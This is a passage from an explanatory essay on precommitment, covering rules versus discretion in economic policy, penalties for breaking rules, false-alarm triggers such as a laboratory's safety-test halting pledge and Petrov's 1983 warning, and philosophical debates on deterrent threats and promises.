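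Anna could make her commitment flexible, and demand $80 unless Ben has already bound himself to the same demand, in which case she will take $20. This prevents the disaster, but if Ben expects it, he has good reason to bind himself. She could instead resolve never to accept less than $50, whatever he has done. That would discourage Ben from binding himself if he knew about it in time, but if he has already done so, they both get nothing.

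## How does uncertainty change the value of committing in advance?

In a commitment race, agents gain by binding themselves early, which means acting on little knowledge. Most precommitments have a milder form of this problem, because the agent settles her response before she learns facts that might have changed it. Economists have discussed the problem mainly as a choice in public policy between *rules*, which fix in advance how a government or central bank will respond, and *discretion*, under which policymakers do whatever seems best each time they decide.

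### The case for rules

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that choosing the best measure each time can lead to a worse result than following a rule, even when policymakers agree on a fixed goal and know what their measures will do. Milton Friedman had favoured rules for a different reason, that governments know too little about when their measures will take effect and how strongly. Discretion had nevertheless long seemed bound to be at least as good as any rule because, as Fischer (1988) describes the older view, policymakers with discretion could simply adopt any desirable policy.

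In one of their examples, society would do best if nobody built houses in a certain flood plain, but if houses are already there, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. If people knew the government would never build the levees, they wouldn't live there. But they expect the government to protect them once enough of them have moved in, so they build houses, and the government then builds the levees.

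Suppose the residents value living on the plain 5 more than living elsewhere, floods would cause 30 in damage, and levees cost taxpayers 20.

| | Residents | Taxpayers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No houses** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Houses with levees** | +5 | −20 | −15 |
| **Houses without levees** | −25 | 0 | −25 |

If people believe a rule against building levees, the total is 0, compared with −15 under discretion, so the rule's value of choosing is +15. If people build houses anyway, the value of following the rule and refusing to protect them is −10. Kavka's case of nuclear deterrence has the same conflict, but here the government can easily avoid it by banning building on the flood plain, so that it never has to leave anyone unprotected.

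Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment in a given year is

*u* = *u*<sub>n</sub> + *λ*(*x*<sup>e</sup> − *x*)

where *x* is inflation, *x*<sup>e</sup> is the inflation people expected, *u*<sub>n</sub> is the natural rate of unemployment, and *λ* is a positive constant. Inflation therefore lowers unemployment only if it is higher than people expected. For illustration, let *u*<sub>n</sub> be 5 and *λ* be 1, and suppose the government wants to keep *u* + *x*²/8 as low as possible. Whatever people expect, it does best to raise inflation to 4%. People can work this out, so they expect 4%, unemployment stays at 5%, and the total is 5 + 2 = 7. If people believed in a rule of zero inflation, the total would be 5. But once they believed it, the government could break the rule, push unemployment down to 1%, and get a total of 1 + 2 = 3. The rule is better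 than discretion by 2, and keeping it in any one year is worse than breaking it by 2.

Kydland and Prescott point out that policymakers who act this way may consider the whole future, but nothing makes them consider how expectations of their decision affected what people did earlier. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks one, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that new rules passed by Congress should take effect only after two years.

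### What a fixed response wastes

The exception for emergencies points to the main argument for discretion, which is that policymakers may learn something after they have fixed their response. In the halting example, there was a 30% chance that the danger was real when the safety test fired, and halting automatically was worth +16. If the laboratory could first find out whether the danger was real, it could halt only when it needed to, which would be worth 0.3 × 100 = +30, or 14 more than halting automatically.

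However, staff who want to continue may conclude that every alarm is false, and then discretion is worth nothing. If *q* is the chance that they will judge honestly, discretion is worth 30*q*, which beats automatic halting only if *q* is above 53%. The case for discretion therefore depends on both how much staff can learn and whether they will use it well.

A rule can prescribe different responses to different circumstances. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* contrasts such rules with a rule of giving no flood relief under any circumstances. If people could list every circumstance in advance and later agree on which one had arisen, they could write a rule that used all the information discretion would use. Commitment wastes information only if the plan leaves it out, because nobody thought of it or because outsiders can't check it.

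Agents can also wait before they commit. Suppose a pledge would last ten years and bring either +5 or −4 a year, with equal probability, and the agent will find out which after one year. Committing now has an expected value of 10 × 0.5 = 5. Waiting a year and committing only if the news is good has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 × 5 = 22.5. But waiting is a poor choice if most of the benefit comes from other people's reactions in the first year, or if a rival might commit first.

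Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, examine what a central bank loses by committing early to a whole path of interest rates instead of choosing again every period. They find that if the bank knows how the economy responds to its policy, and its moves surprise the public, the path it would fix at the outset is the average of the rates it would set by choosing each period. If the bank is still learning how the economy responds, the fixed path generally differs from that average.

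Suppose a bank wants to close a gap of 10, and each unit of policy closes the gap by either 1 or 2, with equal probability. If the bank must choose now and wants to minimize the expected square of the remaining gap, it should choose 6 units, which will either leave a gap of 4 or overshoot by 2. If it could learn the effect first, it would choose either 10 units or 5, an average of 7.5. The early plan is more cautious because it has to do tolerably well in both cases. The bank may also learn about the economy by watching the effects of its own policy. Kitagawa and Martinalli note that neither fixing a path at the outset nor simply choosing again each period takes the value of such experiments into account.

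An early plan can do worse than later choices even when it matches them on average. If each unit is known to close exactly 2, and the gap will turn out to be either 8 or 12, the best fixed plan is 5 units, which closes 10 and misses by 2 either way. Choosing after the gap is known allows 4 units for a gap of 8 or 6 units for a gap of 12, which closes it exactly.

*Commitment Gap via Correlation Gap* (Chawla, Christou and Dang, 2025) puts a limit on the loss from committing in a different kind of problem. A person can choose among several options and must pay to investigate each one. She may commit in advance to how she will investigate each option, whatever she learns about the others, while still deciding as she goes along which to investigate next. The *commitment gap* is the worst-case ratio of the best result she could get without this commitment to the best she could get with it. If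 she can keep only one option, the gap is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, so she can commit and still get at least 63% of the best possible result. If she can keep several options within a limit on their total size, the guarantee falls to about 32%. These figures apply to a fairly mild commitment, because she can still change the order of her investigations. They also leave out adoption effects, since nobody else reacts to her plan.

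### Rules that can be overridden

One compromise is to adopt a rule that policymakers can break if they accept a penalty. Suppose that in the inflation example a crisis occurs one year in ten, and keeping to the rule during a crisis causes a loss of 30. Discretion causes a loss of 2 every year because people expect inflation. The table below gives the average yearly loss under each policy, ignoring any extra inflation that people expect because of possible crises.

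| Policy | Ordinary year | Crisis year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discretion** | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Unbreakable rule** | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| **Rule with a penalty of 5 for breaking it** | 0 | 5 | 0.5 |

A penalty of 5 is more than the 2 the government could gain by breaking the rule in an ordinary year, and less than the 30 it would lose by keeping the rule in a crisis. So the government breaks the rule only when it should. Any penalty between 2 and 30 has this effect, but a larger one wastes more in each crisis. If crises came less than once in fifteen years, even the unbreakable rule would be better than discretion.

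Susanne Lohmann gave this idea its best-known form in a 1992 model, which she summarizes in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003). A politician appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than he does, and keeps the power to dismiss or overrule her, though using it would hurt him politically. In ordinary times, this deters him from using it. In an extreme shock, he would accept the political damage, so she gives way just enough to keep her job. He never has to dismiss her or suffer that damage, but policy still changes when it most needs to.

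The larger the penalty for breaking a rule, the more firmly a policymaker is committed to it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the cost of breaking a rule as a main reason why governments avoid strong commitments to a fixed exchange rate. But if the penalty is too low, the expectation of a crisis can cause one. Suppose people start to expect that the government will abandon its exchange rate, and their precautions raise the yearly cost of defending it from 2 to 8. Because this exceeds the penalty of 5, the government gives up the rate in what would have been an ordinary year. A penalty of 10 would prevent this, but would raise the average cost from 0.5 to 1 a year.

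Lohmann argues that the penalty usually comes from an audience that notices when a government breaks its commitment. Voters can impose a very large penalty, but most of them can't tell a justified breach from an unjustified one. For example, the French government had tied the franc to the German mark. After German reunification, Germany's monetary policy no longer suited France, so the government had good reason to leave the arrangement but would have struggled to explain this to voters. The German central bank announced a target for the money supply every year from 1973 and regularly missed it. Its audience was a small group of specialists who understood its explanations, and its reputation didn't suffer. But such a group can't vote a government out of office, so policymakers can't always find an audience that is both well informed and powerful.

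### Limits on discretion

Sometimes only the agent can tell whether an exception is justified. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study a person who must divide her money between spending and saving. She will learn how much she needs to spend only when the time comes, when she will also be tempted to spend too much. If outsiders could verify her need, she could sign a contract that specified the right amount for each level of need. Since they can't, she has to decide in advance which choices to leave open.

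In the model, she judges a division in advance by *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *c* is what she spends, *k* is what she saves, *U* and *W* measure how much she values these amounts, and *θ* is her need. When she later chooses, she multiplies *W*(*k*) by a number *β* below 1, so her savings count for less. Suppose she has £90, *U* and *W* are logarithms, *β* is 0.8, and *θ* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. The best restriction is then to make her save at least £40.

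| Need (*θ*) | Best spending, judged in advance | Spending if she is free to choose | Spending if she must save £40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | £30 | £35 | £35 |
| 1 | £45 | £50 | £50 |
| 1.25 | £50 | £55 | £50 |
| 1.5 | £54 | £59 | £50 |

No level of need could justify spending more than £54, so the freedom to do so is worthless. The best limit is lower, at £50, because this is the right amount on average for the levels of need at which the limit changes spending. Compared with always spending the right amount, this limit loses about three-fifths as much as complete freedom, and a third as much as fixing spending at £45 in advance.

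Amador and colleagues prove that a simple minimum is the best possible restriction if and only if *F*(*θ*) + (1 − *β*)*θf*(*θ*) never falls as *θ* rises towards the point where the minimum takes effect. Here *f*(*θ*) is the density of a level of need *θ*, and *F*(*θ*) is the chance that her need is no higher than *θ*. Evenly spread needs satisfy this condition, and so does almost any distribution if temptation is weak. The condition fails if the density drops steeply somewhere. Forbidding a range of middle amounts as well then helps, because more of her possible needs would move her to the lower end of the gap than to the higher end.

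In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two other results in the paper. They showed that the best arrangement may deliberately waste money even if there are only two possible levels of need, and that this waste may fall on people with the greatest need. For example, someone might allow herself to spend above the limit if she gives up some of her money, much as Lohmann's politician can overrule the central banker by accepting a loss.

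The same reasoning applies to a government inclined to spend more than its citizens want. A spending cap lets it respond to ordinary changes in need and blocks only its largest requests, which are the least trustworthy.

### Triggers that misfire

So far the agent has known when the trigger has arisen. In practice a trigger is often a test result or a warning, which may be wrong. The 30% chance of real danger in the halting example would arise, for example, if 4% of the systems the laboratory tests are dangerous, and the test detects 75% of these but also fires for 7.3% of the safe ones.

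Real danger and the test fires: 0.04 × 0.75 = 3.0%

No danger and the test fires: 0.96 × 0.073 = 7.0%

The test therefore fires 10% of the time, and the danger is real in 3 out of 10 cases.

Now suppose the test fires for 20% of safe systems. False alarms then make up 0.96 × 0.2 = 19.2% of all tests, and the danger is real in only 3/22.2 = 13.5% of firings. The value of following the pledge becomes

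0.135 × 100 − 0.865 × 20 = −3.8

The test still detects as many dangerous systems as before, and halting still prevents as much harm when the danger is real. But the laboratory should no longer promise to halt whenever the test is positive, and if it has no other evidence, it would do better to continue even then.

Halting breaks even when the chance *p* of real danger satisfies 100*p* = 20(1 − *p*), so

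*p* = 20/120 = 1/6

In general, the break-even probability is the loss from a needless response divided by the sum of that loss and the benefit of a needed one. If halting prevented a loss of 1,000, it would be worthwhile at any probability above about 2%, and a laboratory could accept many false alarms. The share of systems that are dangerous matters as much as the quality of the test. With the original false-alarm rate of 7.3%, halting stops being worthwhile if fewer than about 1.9% of systems are dangerous.

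### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner a few weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and tensions were high, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow, had orders to pass the warning up the chain of command.

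He decided it was a false alarm. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that a real American attack would have used a barrage of missiles to cripple the Soviet Union, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, and the more reliable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The man who saved the world* attributes the alarm to sunlight reflected from clouds.

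Petrov's doubts make sense given the base rates. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites gave a false alarm one night in 1,000. Even if they never missed a real attack, only about 1% of their warnings would be genuine. If the tension that month made an attack ten times more likely, the share would still be only about 9%. The small number of missiles was further evidence of an error.

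If Petrov had passed on the warning, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, so nobody can know whether war would have followed. A system that retaliated automatically would have given nobody the chance to act on their doubts. Yet the theory of deterrence gives a reason for building one, because an enemy can't hope that someone will lose their nerve. In the earlier example of a superpower, a sincere threat left a 5% chance of an attack, and an attack followed by retaliation did 150 units of harm. If automatic retaliation reduced that chance to 3%, it would reduce the expected harm by 0.02 × 150 = 3 units. But retaliating after a false alarm would start a war that might do just as much harm. If so, automatic retaliation is worth having only if the chance of a false launch is below about 3/150, or 2%.

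A plan can include some of Petrov's caution without leaving everything to an officer's judgement. For example, the laboratory whose test fires for 20% of safe systems could promise to halt only if a second test of the same quality also fires. If the two tests' errors are independent, the danger is real in about 37% of cases where both fire, and halting is worth about +24. The value of the pledge in advance rises from −0.8 to +1.5. However, requiring both tests to fire misses 44% of dangerous systems, compared with 25% for one test. The improvement also depends on the tests' errors being independent. In Petrov's case, a second satellite observing the same clouds would have added little, whereas ground radar could contradict the first warning because it worked differently.

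### Situations nobody foresaw

Petrov's superiors could have foreseen that a satellite might give a false alarm, but Lohmann thinks that policymakers also face deep uncertainty, in which they don't know what might happen, which facts will matter, or whether their model of the economy is right. For example, someone designing a central bank can foresee that a recession, bank run or war might justify abandoning an inflation target of 2%, but can't list every event that might. If the target comes with a general exception for unusual circumstances, a politician may invoke the exception to help his own re-election campaign.

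An *escape clause* states a condition under which the promised response is no longer owed. AI developers have included such clauses in some of their safety frameworks. A clause for unforeseen events can't describe the events, so it has to specify who may invoke it and what they must do first. The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott suggested works this way, because it slows every change without anyone having to judge the reasons for it. Halac and Yared similarly conclude that, since no fiscal constitution can cover every shock, it may be best to leave the government some discretion over its budget, even though it tends to overspend.

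Lohmann also recommends planning for a commitment to fail. She borrows the German engineering term *Sollbruchstelle*, for a part designed to break under stress so that the rest of the machine survives. Governments could leave the gold standard, but leaving did great damage to their economies. By contrast, Germany reorganized its central banking system in 1957 and 1992 after long political fights that did not harm the economy. Even when people don't know what might go wrong, they can compare how much damage abandoning each plan would do. This favours commitments that people can replace in an orderly way. But a commitment that is easier to replace is also easier to escape for bad reasons, so the process should still be difficult for the people who want the change.

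### When the probabilities are unknown

People often dislike options whose probabilities they don't know, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. In one common model, an ambiguity-averse person judges each option by its expected result under the worst set of probabilities she thinks possible. Her best plan in advance can then call for a different act from the one that is best later, even if her goals never change.

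Cheng (2021), in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency*, gives the example of a voter choosing between the status quo, which is worth 1 to her, and a new policy, which is equally likely to be worth 3 or 0. A politician who prefers the status quo promises to send her a message that reveals whether the policy is worth 3 or 0, but doesn't tell her which message means which.

| | Before the message | After the message, at worst |
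|---|---|---|
| **New policy** | 1.5 | 0 |
| **Status quo** | 1 | 1 |

Before the message arrives, always choosing the new policy is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, whatever the code is. Once the message arrives, it might mean that the new policy is certainly worthless. If she judges by the worst case, she chooses the status quo, and she would do the same after the other message. So she would be wise to choose this plan in advance but, by her own standard, unwise to follow it.

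The voter would do better to keep to her plan, because she has learned nothing she can use from the message. Cheng reports that if a voter abandons her plan, a politician can use ambiguous messages to make her choose the status quo every time, but that he could get this result at most three-quarters of the time if she knew how his messages worked. If she keeps to her plan, and both of them judge by the worst case, he gains nothing from ambiguity. Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff have developed ways of revising beliefs that keep a person's later choices in line with her plan. However, her beliefs after the message then depend partly on her plan, which is hard to justify if, like Hedden, one thinks a rational person needn't defer to her earlier plans.

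The conflict can also go the other way. Suppose the laboratory knows only that its test fires for between 7.3% and 20% of safe systems. The loss is 100 for continuing despite a real danger and 20 for halting needlessly, so the differences between the options are the same as before.

| | False-alarm rate of 7.3% | False-alarm rate of 20% | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In advance: pledge to halt** | −2.4 | −4.8 | −4.8 |
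| **In advance: never halt** | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| **After the test fires: halt** | −14.0 | −17.3 | −17.3 |
| **After the test fires: continue** | −30.0 | −13.5 | −30.0 |

A laboratory that judges each option by its worst case will reject the pledge in advance, because −4.8 is worse than −4, but will want to halt if the test fires, because −30 is worse than −17.3. Before the test, a high false-alarm rate makes the pledge worse and makes no difference to a laboratory that never halts. After the test fires, a high rate favors continuing, because the alarm is probably false, so the worst case for continuing is a low rate. The laboratory can avoid this conflict by measuring the false-alarm rate before it decides on the pledge. If the rate is below about 15.6%, the pledge is wise both to choose and to follow, and if the rate is higher, it is neither.

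## When is it morally right to commit, and to keep the commitment?

A commitment can serve an agent's aims and still be wrong. Carrying out a threat may harm innocent people, and breaking a promise may let down people who relied on it. Much of the moral argument about commitments concerns nuclear retaliation, which would mostly kill people who had no part in the attack.

### Intending to do wrong

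Hardly anyone would deny that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. Kavka called this the *Wrongful Intentions Principle* in his 1978 article on deterrence, reprinted in his *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987). He thought it easy to see why people believe it. A man whose plan to murder someone fails only because the victim has a heart attack first seems as bad as a murderer. The same goes for conditional intentions. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, he is no better a person because the neighbour happens to stay polite.

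Kavka's counterexample is what he called a *special deterrent situation*. An agent is in one if she reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, she probably has to intend to punish innocent people if it occurs, because a bluff would probably fail.
2. The intention would very likely deter the offence.
3. The harms are very large, and adding up the expected harms and benefits to everyone strongly favours having the intention.
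4. If the offence occurred anyway, she would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the punishment.

Kavka also needs the moral premise that when an enormous amount is at stake, an agent should do whatever has the best expected results. He limits this to cases where she is preventing a disaster, people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, and she runs at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. Even someone who thinks killing the innocent is always wrong could accept this premise, unless he also forbids taking any risk of it. In the earlier superpower example, the premise supports making the threat, but retaliating after an attack would still be wrong.

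Kavka drew three paradoxical conclusions, each of which contradicts something most people believe.

| Kavka's conclusion | The belief it contradicts |
|---|---|
| It can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. | It is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. |
| An act can be right even though no rational and morally good person could perform it. | An act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in that situation. |
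| It can be right for a good person to try to corrupt herself. | It is wrong to make oneself less virtuous on purpose. |

As in the toxin puzzle, a rational and good leader can't intend to do something she expects to have conclusive reasons not to do. She first has to change what she cares about, and she can't do that just by making a pledge. Kavka compares her to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college, hoping to pick up his classmates' habits.

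Kavka imagines how we would judge three people in her position. One refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, and we suspect him of caring too much about his own purity. Another succeeds in corrupting herself, and we wonder how good she was to begin with. We most admire the third, who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails. Kavka concludes that people judge acts largely by their consequences and agents largely by their motives, and wrongly expect the two judgements to match. He sees no fully satisfactory solution.

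### Rejecting the threat

In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Kenny keeps the Wrongful Intentions Principle and condemns the threat. He accepts that a condition sometimes makes an intention legitimate. For example, a judge may intend to imprison a man if a jury convicts him, but only because it is legitimate to imprison a convicted man. If an act is wrong in all circumstances, adding a condition doesn't make it legitimate to intend it.

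Kenny concedes that leaders may not need to intend retaliation, since merely keeping the option open may deter an enemy. But he thinks that if an act is wrong, being willing to do it is wrong too. He also points out that leaders can't maintain the threat unless everyone in the chain of command is ready to obey an order to kill millions of civilians, so the policy makes this readiness part of being a good serviceman. Even a president who had secretly decided never to fire would depend on other people's willingness to fire.

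Kenny also endorses an argument by a Catholic bishop, B. C. Butler, that someone who was certain the condition for acting would never arise couldn't really intend to act, and that since nobody can be certain of this, the intention is real. Kavka replies that his own argument never required certainty, only a good enough chance that the threat will succeed. He complains that Kenny gives no reason for thinking that any chance short of certainty makes the intention wrong, apart from the principle they disagree about.

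Another critic, James Sterba, compares the deterrer to a gunman who sincerely threatens to shoot a man unless he hands over his money. Like the deterrer, the gunman hopes he won't have to carry out his threat, but this doesn't excuse him. Kavka answers that the gunman isn't preventing a serious injustice. If the man had stolen the money from the gunman, who needed it for an operation to save his child's life, it would be much less clear that the threat was wrong. However, this gunman is threatening a thief, while a nuclear threat is aimed at innocent people, so the example leaves out what makes the nuclear case hard.

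In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) compares two imaginary missile defences. One deflects half of all incoming missiles to targets chosen in advance, and its owner chooses enemy cities. The other sends half back to their launch sites, which may happen to be near cities. Both might kill the same number of civilians, but Dworkin thinks only the second is permissible. The first owner's plan depends on civilians being at risk, so if the enemy moved its people out of the cities, he would have to find new ways to endanger them. The second owner could leave his device as it was if the enemy moved its missiles away from its cities.

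Kavka accepts that this reveals a difference in the two owners' values, but he doesn't think it makes the first device impermissible. If dynamite is about to explode in a room, he says, someone inside may throw it out of the window even though it could injure people in the street. This reply misses Dworkin's point, which is to object to plans that work only if innocent people are in danger. The person in the room would be just as safe if the street were empty, so throwing the dynamite resembles sending missiles back to their source.

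His contrast assumes that an agent's intention can affect whether an act is permissible, which some philosophers dispute. Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, discusses cases from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Frances Kamm and Thomas Scanlon in which people seem to act permissibly with bad intentions. Liao argues that other features of these cases distort our judgements, and that intentions do matter in cases without those features.

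Dworkin also asks whether an agent can justify a threat to the people it puts at risk. Suppose a government announces that drunk drivers must pay into a fund for accident victims, whether or not they have hurt anyone. Without the announcement, it would have no right to take money from drivers who had caused no accident. But the drivers know about the rule and can avoid paying by staying sober, so collecting the fines is fair. Announcing a plan can therefore make an act right that would otherwise be wrong. But civilians in an enemy country can't stop their leaders from attacking, so Dworkin concludes that it is wrong to threaten them and therefore wrong to bomb them. Kenny argues in the opposite direction, from the wrongness of the bombing to the wrongness of the threat.

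Kavka thinks this demands too much if it means that everyone at risk must expect to benefit. A quarantine may be justified even though the people it confines would be better off free. But a quarantine confines people because they are a danger to others, and the civilians are not a danger to anyone. The example shows that a policy may leave some people worse off, but not that it may use them as hostages.

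### One person and two verdicts

Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention and wrong to carry it out. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, he says these verdicts are consistent because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts. The person who has done the first and is ready to do the second is harder to judge, because she has protected her country in the best way available but is also prepared to massacre people for no purpose.

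Lewis doesn't despise the retaliator for being vengeful. He thinks vengefulness comes with love of one's country, since people who care about their compatriots are bound to feel hostile towards anyone who attacks them, and that it would be artificial to treasure the love and condemn the vengefulness. But this is only a partial defence, because nuclear retaliation would fall mainly on people whom the enemy government also oppressed, and someone can be patriotic without wanting that kind of revenge. Lewis therefore calls the retaliator a strange mixture of good and evil, and sees no need for an overall verdict unless someone has to decide whether to send her to heaven or hell.

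He also argues that actual nuclear deterrence doesn't require such a person. After an attack, a president wouldn't know how much of the country had survived, or whether a limited counterattack might save what was left. The president could therefore intend to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it seemed right at the time. Lewis thinks an enemy would find even that terrifying. If so, forming a more ruthless intention would create a needless danger, so it would be wrong both to form the intention and to carry it out. This is an attractive way to avoid the conflict, but it works only if the more limited threat is enough to deter.

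Kroon keeps Kavka's distinction between judging options and judging agents, but denies that the leader must be corrupt. On his view, an option is rational or right because of its own features, and a good agent is disposed to choose such options. A disposition needn't show itself in every possible situation. A glass is still fragile even if it wouldn't break under some strange conditions. Similarly, a leader may be rational and good today even if she would retaliate after seeing her country destroyed.

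Kroon explains how she could form the intention without giving up her values. She imagines the attack, feels the anger anyone would feel, and finds herself deciding to take revenge. Her enemies know that ordinary decent people react this way. She then keeps the weapons ready and avoids procedures that would slow their use, even though she knows using the weapons would be wrong.

The leader's imagination may be a poor guide, however. People who feel brave while watching a film often act differently in real danger, and Kroon accepts that this is a serious problem for deterrence. He also says that if the leader is still rational when the attack comes, she won't retaliate. So the threat frightens the enemy only because she might stop being rational and good. In *Just Imagine* (2004), Kroon admits that this can look more like intending to become an irrational and immoral person than intending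 to do something that fits her own goals. His account shows how a decent person could come to make such a threat, but she would still be taking the risk Kavka describes.

### Rules to follow and rules to teach

The same conflict arises for moral rules. *Rule consequentialists* hold that people should follow the rules that would have the best consequences, even when breaking one would do more good on a particular occasion. George Berkeley wrote in 1712 that rules aim at the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*).

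There are two main ways to decide which rules are best. Under a *compliance* version of the theory, the best rules are those that would have the best results if people followed them. Under an *acceptance* version, they are those that would have the best results if people believed in them and tried to follow them, including the results of any mistakes people made.

Suppose 100 people a year are tempted to break a promise. In 10 cases, breaking it would do 3 units more good than keeping it. In the other 90, breaking it would do 2 units of harm. People who accept a rule allowing them to break promises when that does more good will break their promises in all 10 of the first cases. But because they tend to judge in their own favour, they will also do so in 30 of the other 90.

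| Rule | If people follow it perfectly | If people accept it |
|---|---|---|
| **Always keep promises** | 0 | 0 |
| **Break a promise if that does more good** | 10 × 3 = +30 | 30 − 30 × 2 = −30 |

Although the flexible rule is better to follow, the strict rule is better to teach. The flexible rule would be worth teaching only if people wrongly broke fewer than 15 promises. Even if they made no mistakes, they might trust each other's promises less once they knew that everyone accepted the flexible rule. If this adoption effect reduced total value by more than 30, the strict rule would again be better to teach.

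A compliance version faces the objection that it adds nothing to doing the most good each time. Whenever breaking a rule would have better results, the rule can be improved by adding an exception, until the only rule left is to do whatever is best. Acceptance versions avoid this because people can't learn or reliably apply endless exceptions. Richard Brandt judged moral codes by what would happen if they were current in a society. Brad Hooker, in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), asks what would happen if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized a code, and he counts the burden of teaching it. He assumes less than universal acceptance because a code also has to work when some people reject it. A rule against all use of force, for example, might be ideal if everyone followed it but disastrous if a few people didn't.

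Nuclear threats are awkward for acceptance versions of rule consequentialism. If everyone accepted a rule requiring retaliation, perhaps nobody would attack, so accepting the rule might have excellent results even though carrying it out would be terrible. A rule consequentialist might then have to say that retaliation is right. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* notes that Hooker allows exceptions where following a rule would cause disaster. This would rule out retaliation, but an enemy who knew that leaders accepted the exception would have less to fear, so the code would lose some of the benefit of requiring retaliation.

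Critics also call rule consequentialism incoherent, because someone who cares about good results seems to have no reason to follow a rule when breaking it would clearly produce better results. Hooker replies that his theory doesn't depend on an overriding aim of producing the most good. He argues for it on the grounds that it fits and explains people's considered moral beliefs. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it won't satisfy people who chose the rules only because they produce good results.

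### Blameless wrongdoing

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one. She helps her child because she loves him. If people should always do what has the best results, Clare acts wrongly. But her love for her child makes things go better on the whole, and it would be wrong for her to get rid of it. Parfit called her choice *blameless wrongdoing*.

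*Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* describes a similar case. A judicial official may have the best character for his job and therefore be unable to cause an innocent person's death, even in the rare case where causing it would have the best results overall.

*Global consequentialists* extend this approach to everything that has consequences. They judge an act by its results, a rule by the results of accepting it, and a motive by the results of having it. The official can then have the best motives and do the wrong thing, and both verdicts stand. But he can't have the best motives and also perform the best act. He may reasonably ask which he should have aimed for, and separate rankings of motives and acts don't settle this. He can compare combinations of character and conduct, but he then has to include the wrong acts that his good character leads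 him to do.

Parfit's defence of Clare as a blameless wrongdoer doesn't cover a leader who retaliates after deterrence has failed. Clare's love for her child will go on doing good after she has helped him, so she has a reason to keep it. The leader's readiness to retaliate was useful, but her desire for revenge now protects nobody, and she should get rid of it if she can. At most, someone could excuse her by saying that she had no time to change.

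### Promises that should not have been made

Nadia promises to lend Tom her van on Saturday so he can move house. Tom had hired a van for £60, but he cancels it and gets a refund. Nadia then remembers that she had already promised her van to her brother. If she tells Tom on Tuesday, he can hire another for £60, but by Friday it would cost him £150.

| What Nadia does | What Tom pays |
|---|---|
| Never makes the promise | £60 |
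| Keeps the promise | £0 |
| Withdraws it on Tuesday | £60 |
| Withdraws it on Friday | £150 |

Legal writers distinguish two ways of measuring Tom's loss. His *reliance* loss is how much worse off he is than if she had never promised, which is nothing on Tuesday and £90 on Friday. His *expectation* loss is how much worse off he is than if she had kept her word, which is £60 on Tuesday and £150 on Friday.

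T. M. Scanlon draws a similar distinction in his account of promising in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that someone who intentionally or carelessly leads another person to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent any significant loss that person would suffer if it didn't happen. She can warn him in time, compensate him, or do what he expects. A promise creates a stronger duty. Nadia deliberately gave Tom an assurance that she knew he wanted, and they both understood this, so she must lend him the van unless he releases her or she has a special justification. If she warned him on Tuesday that she wouldn't lend it, she would prevent his reliance loss but still break her promise.

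Critics say this account is circular. Tom may expect the van only because he thinks Nadia is bound by her promise, while on Scanlon's view she is bound because she has led him to expect it. The account also does not easily explain why Nadia would wrong Tom by breaking her promise if he had never believed her and had kept his booking. David Owens and others argue that a promise matters because it gives the other person authority over what the promisor does. On this view, Tom has a claim to the van even if he never relied on getting it. The two accounts usually lead to the same conclusions in practice, but reliance helps determine how serious a breach is and how much the promisor must do to put it right.

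Whether Nadia must keep a promise that she shouldn't have made depends on what was wrong with it. If it was just inconvenient for her, she must still keep it, since promises would be of little use if people had to keep them only when they wanted to. If she had promised to help Tom beat someone up, she would have no duty to do it, and Tom would have no right to complain. In fact, she promised the same van to both Tom and her brother. That was wrong, but Tom didn't know about her brother, so her mistake doesn't cancel his claim. She can't keep both promises, so she should normally break whichever would do less harm to break, and make up for it as far as she can.

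The bootstrapping objection is therefore much weaker against promises than against private decisions. The researcher who decided to hold a workshop couldn't give herself a reason to go ahead just by deciding. Nadia has a reason to lend the van because her promise gave somebody else a claim to it.

### Release and changed circumstances

Tom can release Nadia from her promise, but she can't release herself. Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that nobody can be bound only to himself, because he could release himself whenever he liked. If he was right, a private resolution creates no duty of this kind.

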